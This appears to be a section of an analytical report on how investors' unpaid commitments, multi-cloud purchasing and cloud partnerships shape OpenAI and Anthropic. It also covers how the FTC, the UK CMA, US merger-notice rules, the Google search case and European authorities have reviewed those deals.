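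### Whether unpaid money brings influence of its own

An investor that has promised a lab more money might be able to influence the lab before paying. The lab may avoid decisions the investor would dislike, particularly if the investor judges or controls whether the conditions for payment are met.

The clearest example comes from SoftBank, a Japanese investor outside the group of four. In spring 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise by the end of the year. Up to $20 billion therefore depended on a decision about how OpenAI should be governed. OpenAI completed the reorganisation in October. It already wanted to reorganise, so the condition probably affected the timing and its bargaining position with Microsoft more than the decision itself. Such a deadline weakens a lab in talks with anyone whose consent it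 needs.

Microsoft may also have gained influence from unpaid money in November 2023. Press reports at the time said OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised that January, and that much of the investment was to come as cloud credits. The directors who dismissed Altman were therefore in conflict with the company that was to supply most of OpenAI's money and computing power. It is impossible to separate the effect of the unpaid money from that of Microsoft's job offers.

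This kind of influence is limited because the lab can enforce a signed contract in court, and the usual conditions leave little to argue about. A rising share price also makes the investor want to pay. Amazon put $5 billion into the Series H round at once, as Anthropic (2026) announced, although it could have left all its promised money in its Anthropic facility, to be released only as it delivered capacity.

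An investor's influence depends most on how much the lab needs the money. Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion before fees from its listing and the sale to its suppliers. Together with the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September, that comes to roughly $250 billion, before subtracting what it has spent since.

| Unpaid commitment | What releases the money | Importance to the lab |
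| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon to Anthropic, up to $15 billion | Amazon's delivery of capacity | About 6% of Anthropic's roughly $250 billion |
| Google to Anthropic, up to $10 billion | Revenue targets that Google can apply | About 4% of the same sum |
| Amazon to OpenAI, $35 billion | Secret milestones, a stock market listing, or Amazon's own choice | 29% of the $122 billion that investors committed in OpenAI's 2026 round |
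| Microsoft to OpenAI, $1.1 billion | Terms not published | About 8% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue |

Amazon controls the condition attached to its Anthropic facility, but this gives it less influence than it normally would because Anthropic can now do without the money. Google's targets give it little leverage over Anthropic for the same reason. These terms would have mattered far more before the listing, and certainly before 2026.

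The $35 billion for OpenAI is different, because OpenAI was far from covering its costs in 2025 and could lose the money by ending its commercial agreement with Amazon early. Amazon cannot refuse to pay just because it dislikes one of OpenAI's decisions, but its negotiators will know what OpenAI could lose whenever the two companies discuss prices or new products.

Money that investors have promised but not yet paid has not stopped either lab from working with those investors' rivals, the decision most likely to annoy the investors. OpenAI signed its deal with Amazon while Microsoft still owed it more than $1 billion. Anthropic agreed to take five gigawatts of capacity from Google and Broadcom, and more from SpaceX, in the same weeks that it opened Amazon's facility.

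### What using several providers changes

A lab that can move its work elsewhere has less reason to give in to any one provider. For example, each supplier that OpenAI added made Microsoft's exclusive rights harder to enforce and less useful, until Microsoft gave them up in exchange for lower costs.

Anthropic has spread its purchases from the start, but mostly among companies that compete with it. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI subsidiary all sell their own models. Anthropic writes that the three large cloud providers "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Using all three protects Anthropic from a decision by one of them, but not from a change that benefits all three, such as higher marketplace fees.

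Anthropic has committed much less money to suppliers that don't build leading models. Cape Fear Advisors reports that it has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, 4% of the minimum it has promised to the three large cloud providers. OpenAI is better placed because its largest known computing contract is with Oracle, which does not build leading models.

Moving work between suppliers also takes time and money, because engineers have to adapt a lab's software to each type of chip. A program tuned for Trainium will not run efficiently on a TPU without more work. If Anthropic moved work from Amazon to Google because of a disagreement, it would still owe Amazon the full minimum payments, so its threat to leave is most credible for capacity it has not yet bought.

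## Whether the deals concentrate the market, and what regulators have done

Competition authorities consider not only the lab and its investors but also smaller labs that need the same chips, and the people and businesses that pay for AI. Between 2023 and 2025, US and UK authorities examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, but did not block or change any of them. Non-voting shares and convertible notes gave the authorities few grounds to intervene, and most of the money that Amazon and Google have paid Anthropic came after the reviews ended.

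### How the deals could reduce competition

#### Less capacity for other labs

In 2023 and 2024, cloud providers had too few AI chips for everyone who wanted them. One provider complained in a document it gave the FTC that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers", who were also getting steep discounts. (GPUs are the most common kind of AI chip.) A provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups, which needed chips for short periods and couldn't commit to long contracts.

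Large customers can crowd out small ones even when the provider has not invested in them. Owning part of a lab gives the provider an extra motive to favour it, though the motive is weak at the usual stakes. Suppose the invented cloud firm with the 10% stake has one data hall left to rent. Its lab offers $100 million a year and would make a $20 million profit from using the machines. The firm's share of that profit is $2 million, so renting to the lab for $100 million is worth as much to it as renting to a rival for $102 million. A rival that offers $103 million should still get the hall, unless the firm also expects the lab to win customers from a rival left without machines.

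The size and length of the contracts probably do more to concentrate the market than the stakes do. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed for so much capacity that later labs have to bid for what is left. Anthropic paid much more for capacity it bought at short notice in 2026, and a smaller lab would find those prices harder to afford.

#### The cost of switching provider

OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure when it made Microsoft its cloud provider in July 2019, and its public code showed that it was still moving them in December 2020. FTC staff cite this as an example of the technical difficulty of changing providers. Adapting software to different chips adds to that difficulty, and providers may also charge a lab for moving its data out.

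Smaller cloud companies can suffer from this too. If the largest AI customers are tied to three providers, a fourth has trouble growing large enough to offer other labs a real alternative.

Part of this concern has weakened since the staff finished, because both labs now use several providers and Microsoft's exclusive rights no longer bind OpenAI. But the new contracts are far larger. According to public reports the staff collected, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. Its minimum is now about 27 times as large with Amazon and 40 times as large with Google. These commitments mean that Anthropic must keep paying its existing providers even though it can add new ones fairly easily.

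#### What investors learn

The FTC staff found that one provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models and could see its partner's weekly revenue trends. Another partnership let engineers from one company work inside the other, an arrangement that one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One provider valued its partnership as a "crystal ball" for the infrastructure AI would need in the years ahead.

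A provider without a partner lab has to guess at these things, so it may build the wrong kind of data centre or learn too late which products customers want. Anthropic describes in its prospectus the risk that a provider could use such information against its partner, but the staff did not establish that any provider had done so.

#### Stakes in competing labs

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia now own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google owns about 13% of Anthropic and sells Gemini models that compete with Anthropic's Claude. When the FTC collected its documents, none of the three cloud providers it studied (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) had invested in both labs, so the staff did not study the effects of one company owning shares in competing labs.

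A company that owns a stake in a competitor loses less when a customer switches to that competitor. Suppose a customer worth $100 of profit leaves Gemini for Claude, and Anthropic makes the same profit from it. Google loses $100 but gets about $13 back through its stake in Anthropic, so it has slightly less reason to cut Gemini's price to keep the customer. Google would get back more if it also rented Anthropic the machines that serve the customer.

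A price war between two labs hurts an investor that owns part of both. Amazon's $15 billion bought just under 2% of OpenAI, and the full $50 billion would buy nearly 6%. Because Amazon can buy the remaining shares in that commitment at a fixed price, it already gains from any rise in their value before paying for them.

Amazon has no say over who runs either lab, so it cannot order them to keep their prices high. It could act on an interest in high prices only through its own decisions, such as the fees it charges for selling both labs' models.

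### The case for the deals

The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon's partnership with AI firm Anthropic* reports that, after the UK authority closed its review of the deal, an Amazon spokesperson said the investment was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI". The argument is that Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build their own models, and a lab that wanted to challenge them needed billions of dollars before it had much revenue. By investing, the cloud providers gave customers one more supplier.

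CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, told the UK authority it was implausible that Amazon and Anthropic together supplied 25% of general-purpose AI models, because the authority itself had counted more than 300 competitors developing them (CCIA, 2024). CCIA also said there were no credible reports that Anthropic would have competed with Amazon in cloud services without the partnership.

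The count of 300 proves little, since most of those developers could not offer a business a substitute for Claude. The point about cloud services also looks weaker than it did. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic entered the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market analysts Synergy Research Group. Synergy most likely counts Anthropic's sales of access to its models over the internet. Anthropic provides that access largely on rented machines, so it competes more with Amazon's model marketplace than with Amazon's data centres.

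Whether the labs could have raised the money elsewhere depends on the year. The FTC staff found that cloud providers were by far the largest source of funding and computing for the two labs, though not the only one. In 2026, investors other than the large cloud providers put about $50 billion into Anthropic's Series H round, and the public bought most of the shares in its listing. Anthropic no longer needs Amazon or Google as shareholders. But when these later investors bought in, it already had billions in revenue, which it might never have earned without the money and computing it got in 2023.

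One piece of evidence counts against the claim that the deals only add competitors. The executives told each other that it made no sense to pay for both a partner's models and their own, and they considered dropping their own. That would have replaced one model developer with another. All three providers kept building models, however, which makes the claim more convincing than it would have been in 2023.

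### Cloud market shares

Even if the deals give customers more models to choose from, they could strengthen the three cloud providers. Synergy estimates each provider's share of business spending on cloud infrastructure.

| Quarter | Total spending | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $107 billion | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $119 billion | 28% | 21% | 14% |
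| Third quarter of 2026 | $168 billion | About 26% | Just under 20% | About 16% |

The 2025 figures come from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) and TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, which repeats Synergy's data. For 2026, Haranas reports that Amazon lost three percentage points in a year, Google gained three and Microsoft also lost share. The last row applies those changes to the 2025 figures.

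The three together held roughly 61% to 62% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as a year earlier. Their combined share had risen from 61% to 63% over the two years before that. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives 67% for the second quarter of 2026, but the three companies' separate shares don't add up to that. The higher figure probably covers a narrower category of cloud services, so it isn't good evidence of a jump in concentration.

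Antitrust economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. In the cloud market, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together contributed about 1,410 points in 2025. That fell to about 1,300 in 2026 because Amazon, the largest, lost share. Smaller providers' squared shares add little. By this measure the cloud market is below the 1,800 points above which US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated, and it has become slightly less concentrated during the largest wave of AI deals.

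The shares and points don't settle whether the deals concentrate the market, because they cover every kind of cloud service, including ordinary data storage. The UK's competition authority provisionally treated capacity with AI chips as a separate market, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google all had strong positions. Newer companies have grown fast in this part of the business. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, grew from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years. SpaceX and Anthropic both entered the ten largest providers in the third quarter of 2026.

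Anthropic helped create that last competitor. At full delivery, Anthropic's payments to SpaceX's AI subsidiary will come to about $9.3 billion a quarter, more than 5% of what all businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter. The two labs buy so much that their choice of supplier alone can shift market shares. Google's cloud sales rose 103% in the year to that quarter (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*), and Anthropic is one of its largest customers.

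### The FTC's staff report

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions about their business even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. The FTC used this power in January 2024 to question the five companies in the three partnerships. The companies sent documents and written answers until that September, and the FTC published its staff's report on January 17, 2025.

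The staff found that the agreements gave the providers part of some labs' revenue as well as shares, and that some of the companies thought a provider might one day buy its partner outright. At least one lab had to keep the models it offered through its partner's cloud as good and as new as the ones it sold directly. In effect, it could not draw customers away from the provider's marketplace by giving its own customers earlier access or much better models. Some agreements also limited a lab's dealings with other providers.

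The staff called their concerns about capacity, switching and information "areas to watch", and wrote that judging the effects on competition would require facts from other companies in the market. They had questioned only the five partners, so any startup that couldn't get chips, or cloud company that lost a customer, could appear in the study only through press reports. The staff did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally.

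Technologists at the FTC wrote on the day the staff report was published that the partnerships had included more than $20 billion of investment. The report's table adds up to $24.3 billion, but it counts some promised money as invested. Amazon and Microsoft still had to pay at least $4 billion of that total, so the labs had received at most about $20 billion.

#### The commissioners' statements

All the commissioners agreed to publish the facts, but two objected to the section on competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and noted that the staff had acknowledged this.

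Ferguson thought the partnerships could harm competition. He wrote that the FTC must ensure that large technology firms "do not control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats". He also warned that hasty rules could drive AI development abroad. His dissent matters more than most because he became the FTC's chair three days later.

Holyoak (2025) joined his objection in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, but thought the study "leaves no doubt" about the significant part that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play in shaping AI markets. She wanted the agency to look next at whether contracts between such companies could restrict free speech, which the staff had not studied.

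Lina Khan, then in her last days as chair, drew a firmer conclusion in the FTC's press release, saying that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive startups of what they need. The word "can" is accurate, since the staff had found contracts that make these harms possible but had not measured any harm. Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, an opinion piece, claimed that the investigation "found nothing". In fact, the staff made detailed findings on contract terms, and a study that did not test for harm cannot show that there was none.

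### The UK reviews

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, went further than the FTC because it made formal decisions. It can examine a deal only if the deal gives one company enough control over another. UK law recognises three degrees of control:

- *Material influence* is the ability to affect another company's commercial policy, meaning its strategy and how it behaves in the market.
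- *De facto control* is the ability to decide that policy without owning a majority of the votes.
- Full legal control normally comes with a majority of the votes.

A company can have material influence over a lab without owning any shares in it. The CMA looks at votes and board seats, but also at whether the lab depends so heavily on the company as a supplier, distributor or lender that it has to take the company's wishes into account. A rise from material influence to de facto control counts as a new merger.

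The CMA also needs a sufficient link with the UK. At the time of its decisions on Anthropic, either the lab's UK revenue had to exceed £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA generally has four months to act after a completed deal becomes public.

| Partnership | Decision | Degree of influence | Why the CMA took it no further |
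| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 27, 2024 | Left undecided | Too little UK revenue and too small a share of supply |
| Google and Anthropic | November 19, 2024 | Below material influence | The two companies remained separate |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 5, 2025 | A high degree of material influence | No rise to de facto control |

#### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic by the time the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued its decision, *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). All of it was in notes convertible into non-voting shares. The CMA thought that Anthropic's computing and distribution contracts with Amazon, together with Amazon's right to consult Anthropic's managers, could in principle contribute to material influence. It did not have to decide whether Amazon had such influence, because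 Anthropic's UK revenue was below £70 million and the CMA found no product for which the two companies together supplied a quarter of the market.

Amazon had also obtained the right to be told first if control of Anthropic looked likely to change, and to have a set time to make its own offer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. This might discourage rivals from bidding, since they would know Amazon could respond.

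Less than two months after the decision, Amazon announced another $4 billion for Anthropic. Its total had reached $18 billion by June 2026, so the CMA had reviewed less than a quarter of the money. Anthropic has also almost certainly passed the revenue threshold on which the decision rested, even though Parliament raised it to £100 million from January 2025. At the exchange rate the CMA used in 2024, that is about $126 million, or less than 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The CMA would still have to identify a recent change in Amazon's influence, because the four-month limit for reviewing the earlier investments has passed.

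#### Google and Anthropic

The CMA did decide whether Google had influence over Anthropic. In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), it found that Google had no votes or board seat. Google did have a right to advise Anthropic's management on important business matters, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while reviewing Amazon's deal, although the first version of the letter granting them dated from October 2022.

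The CMA then asked whether Anthropic depended on Google for computing capacity, sales or money. Anthropic also bought computing capacity from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and had many investors. In the companies' internal documents, the CMA found frequent contact, mostly about technical matters, and no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google.

The CMA was judging Anthropic as it stood in 2024, when public reports put Google's investments at no more than about $2.55 billion, including money it had only agreed to pay. Google has since paid about $33 billion and become the supplier to which Anthropic owes its largest minimum payments. But Anthropic also has more suppliers and far more money of its own, so the CMA might well reach the same answer today under the same test.

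The CMA pointed out that any notes Google converted later would become non-voting shares, but it did not consider how many more shares Google might buy.

#### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since its first investment in 2019. The CMA did not examine that investment at the time because the AI industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By 2023 it was too late to do so, and the CMA could act only if Microsoft's influence had since grown into de facto control. It began to look into this after Microsoft helped Sam Altman return as chief executive in November 2023.

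The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had been influential in the events surrounding Altman's dismissal and return to OpenAI but had not driven them. Microsoft had no part in the decision to dismiss him, and OpenAI's staff and executives did much to bring him back.

The CMA found stronger signs of influence in the ordinary running of the partnership. Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI through its supply of computing capacity and its rights over OpenAI's technology. In early 2023, for instance, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft could not materially influence it, but in September 2024 it described the pressure Microsoft could apply through five essential inputs, which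 the published decision does not name.

But OpenAI had also raised money elsewhere, agreed a deal with Apple and, in January 2025, won the right to buy some computing capacity from others. The CMA gave particular weight to this last change, which came only weeks before its decision. In the CMA's view, Microsoft could influence OpenAI's decisions but not make them. The CMA added that this was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

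Some critics suspected political pressure. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who said that large technology firms had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. Critics also pointed out that the CMA decided the case one day after launching its inquiry. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) confirms this, but also shows that the CMA first asked for comments in December 2023. The single day is poor evidence of haste because the CMA did its work in the 15 months before the formal launch.

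The CMA wrote that Microsoft had "invested over $13 billion", although more than $1 billion of its commitment was still unpaid. Correcting the figure would probably not have changed the CMA's decision, but the unpaid money gave OpenAI one more reason to depend on Microsoft.

The CMA limited its conclusion to the partnership "in its current form". It knew that OpenAI planned to reorganise, but not what shares or rights Microsoft would get, so it left those out of its assessment. On balance, the reorganisation and Microsoft's later loss of its exclusive rights seem to have reduced Microsoft's power over OpenAI.

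### Whether US merger law counts an unpaid commitment

Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before a large purchase of voting securities and then usually wait 30 days. The minimum size in 2026 is about $134 million, far below any of the investments in this field. Whether an investor must notify therefore depends on whether it is buying voting securities, which let their owner vote for the company's directors.

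| What the investor has | Notice when it signs or buys | Notice later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voting stock | Yes, above the minimum size | Sometimes, when it buys more |
| Non-voting stock | No | Only if it turns into voting stock |
| Convertible note | No | Before it converts into voting stock |
| Option to buy voting stock | No | Before the investor uses the option |
| Promise to buy voting stock later | Not for the promise alone | Before the purchase |

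Exceptions include one for investors that buy no more than 10% of a company's votes purely as an investment, though the company's competitors usually cannot rely on it.

Under these rules, Google did not need to notify anyone before it bought $10 billion of Anthropic's stock at the listing, because Class N shares carry no vote for directors. Amazon's notes convert into the same class, so converting them does not require notice either. By contrast, Nvidia's $5 billion purchase of Intel stock in 2025 brought ordinary votes, and Nvidia waited for the FTC to clear it.

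The authorities do not count an unpaid commitment as a purchase, which is roughly how Amazon's balance sheet treats it. Companies may notify a deal once they have a letter of intent or a contract, but they normally have to complete it within a year of the end of the waiting period. A notice filed in early 2026 for Amazon's $35 billion commitment to OpenAI would therefore not cover a purchase in 2028. If the stock turns out to carry a vote for directors, Amazon must notify shortly before it buys. Its letter with OpenAI allows an extra 20 business days for regulatory reasons, about as long as the waiting period.

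The authorities can sue over a deal that needed no notice, even after the money has been paid. The Clayton Act forbids any purchase of stock, voting or not, whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". But without a notice, the authorities have to learn the terms some other way, as the FTC did with its 6(b) orders. By then, the lab may have spent the money and the two companies may be hard to separate.

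### The attempt to make Google give up its AI holdings

The US government came closest to undoing one of these investments in a case about search engines. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search. That November, the Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and give up its interests in AI companies that could compete with its search engine. Google's stake in Anthropic would have been among them.

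The department feared that Google would buy influence over the next generation of competitors, since people were starting to ask chatbots questions they had once typed into a search engine. Anthropic objected, telling the court that forcing Google to sell its stake would lower Anthropic's value and make it harder for the company to raise money, which would help its larger rivals.

In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped the demand and asked only that Google give notice of future AI investments. It said evidence from AI companies had persuaded it that a ban could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. In effect, it accepted the investors' argument that taking the money away could hurt Google's challengers more than Google.

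In his September 2025 ruling on remedies, Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome, but he barred Google from exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine and its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He gave much weight to the rise of AI companies, which he thought better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been for many years. Google kept its stake in Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.

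Google and the government both appealed in early 2026. The government had dropped its demand that Google sell its AI holdings before the ruling, so the appeals are unlikely to revive it. Google's stake in Anthropic has meanwhile grown, and was worth $147 billion at Anthropic's listing price.

### Europe, and the turn towards cloud services

The European Commission can review a merger only if one company gains lasting control of another, which is harder to show than material influence. It concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft had not gained such control over OpenAI. It then asked the companies whether Microsoft's exclusive rights harmed competitors, but this question became much less relevant when Microsoft gave up those rights in April 2026. Germany's competition authority decided in 2023 that Microsoft did not need its approval, because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany when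 Microsoft first invested. It left open a new review if Microsoft increased its influence.

More recent action in all three places concerns the cloud providers' own businesses rather than their stakes in the labs:

- In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the stricter rules of its Digital Markets Act, and aimed to finish in about a year.
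- In the UK, a CMA inquiry group recommended in July 2025 that the authority consider special rules for the same two companies.
- In the US, Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the FTC was questioning Microsoft's competitors about its cloud, software licensing and AI businesses.

If these inquiries led a regulator to cut the fees for moving data, or to make the providers' services work together more easily, OpenAI and Anthropic could shift work between clouds at lower cost. Such rules would not affect the providers' shares, notes or unpaid promises, or the minimum payments the labs owe.
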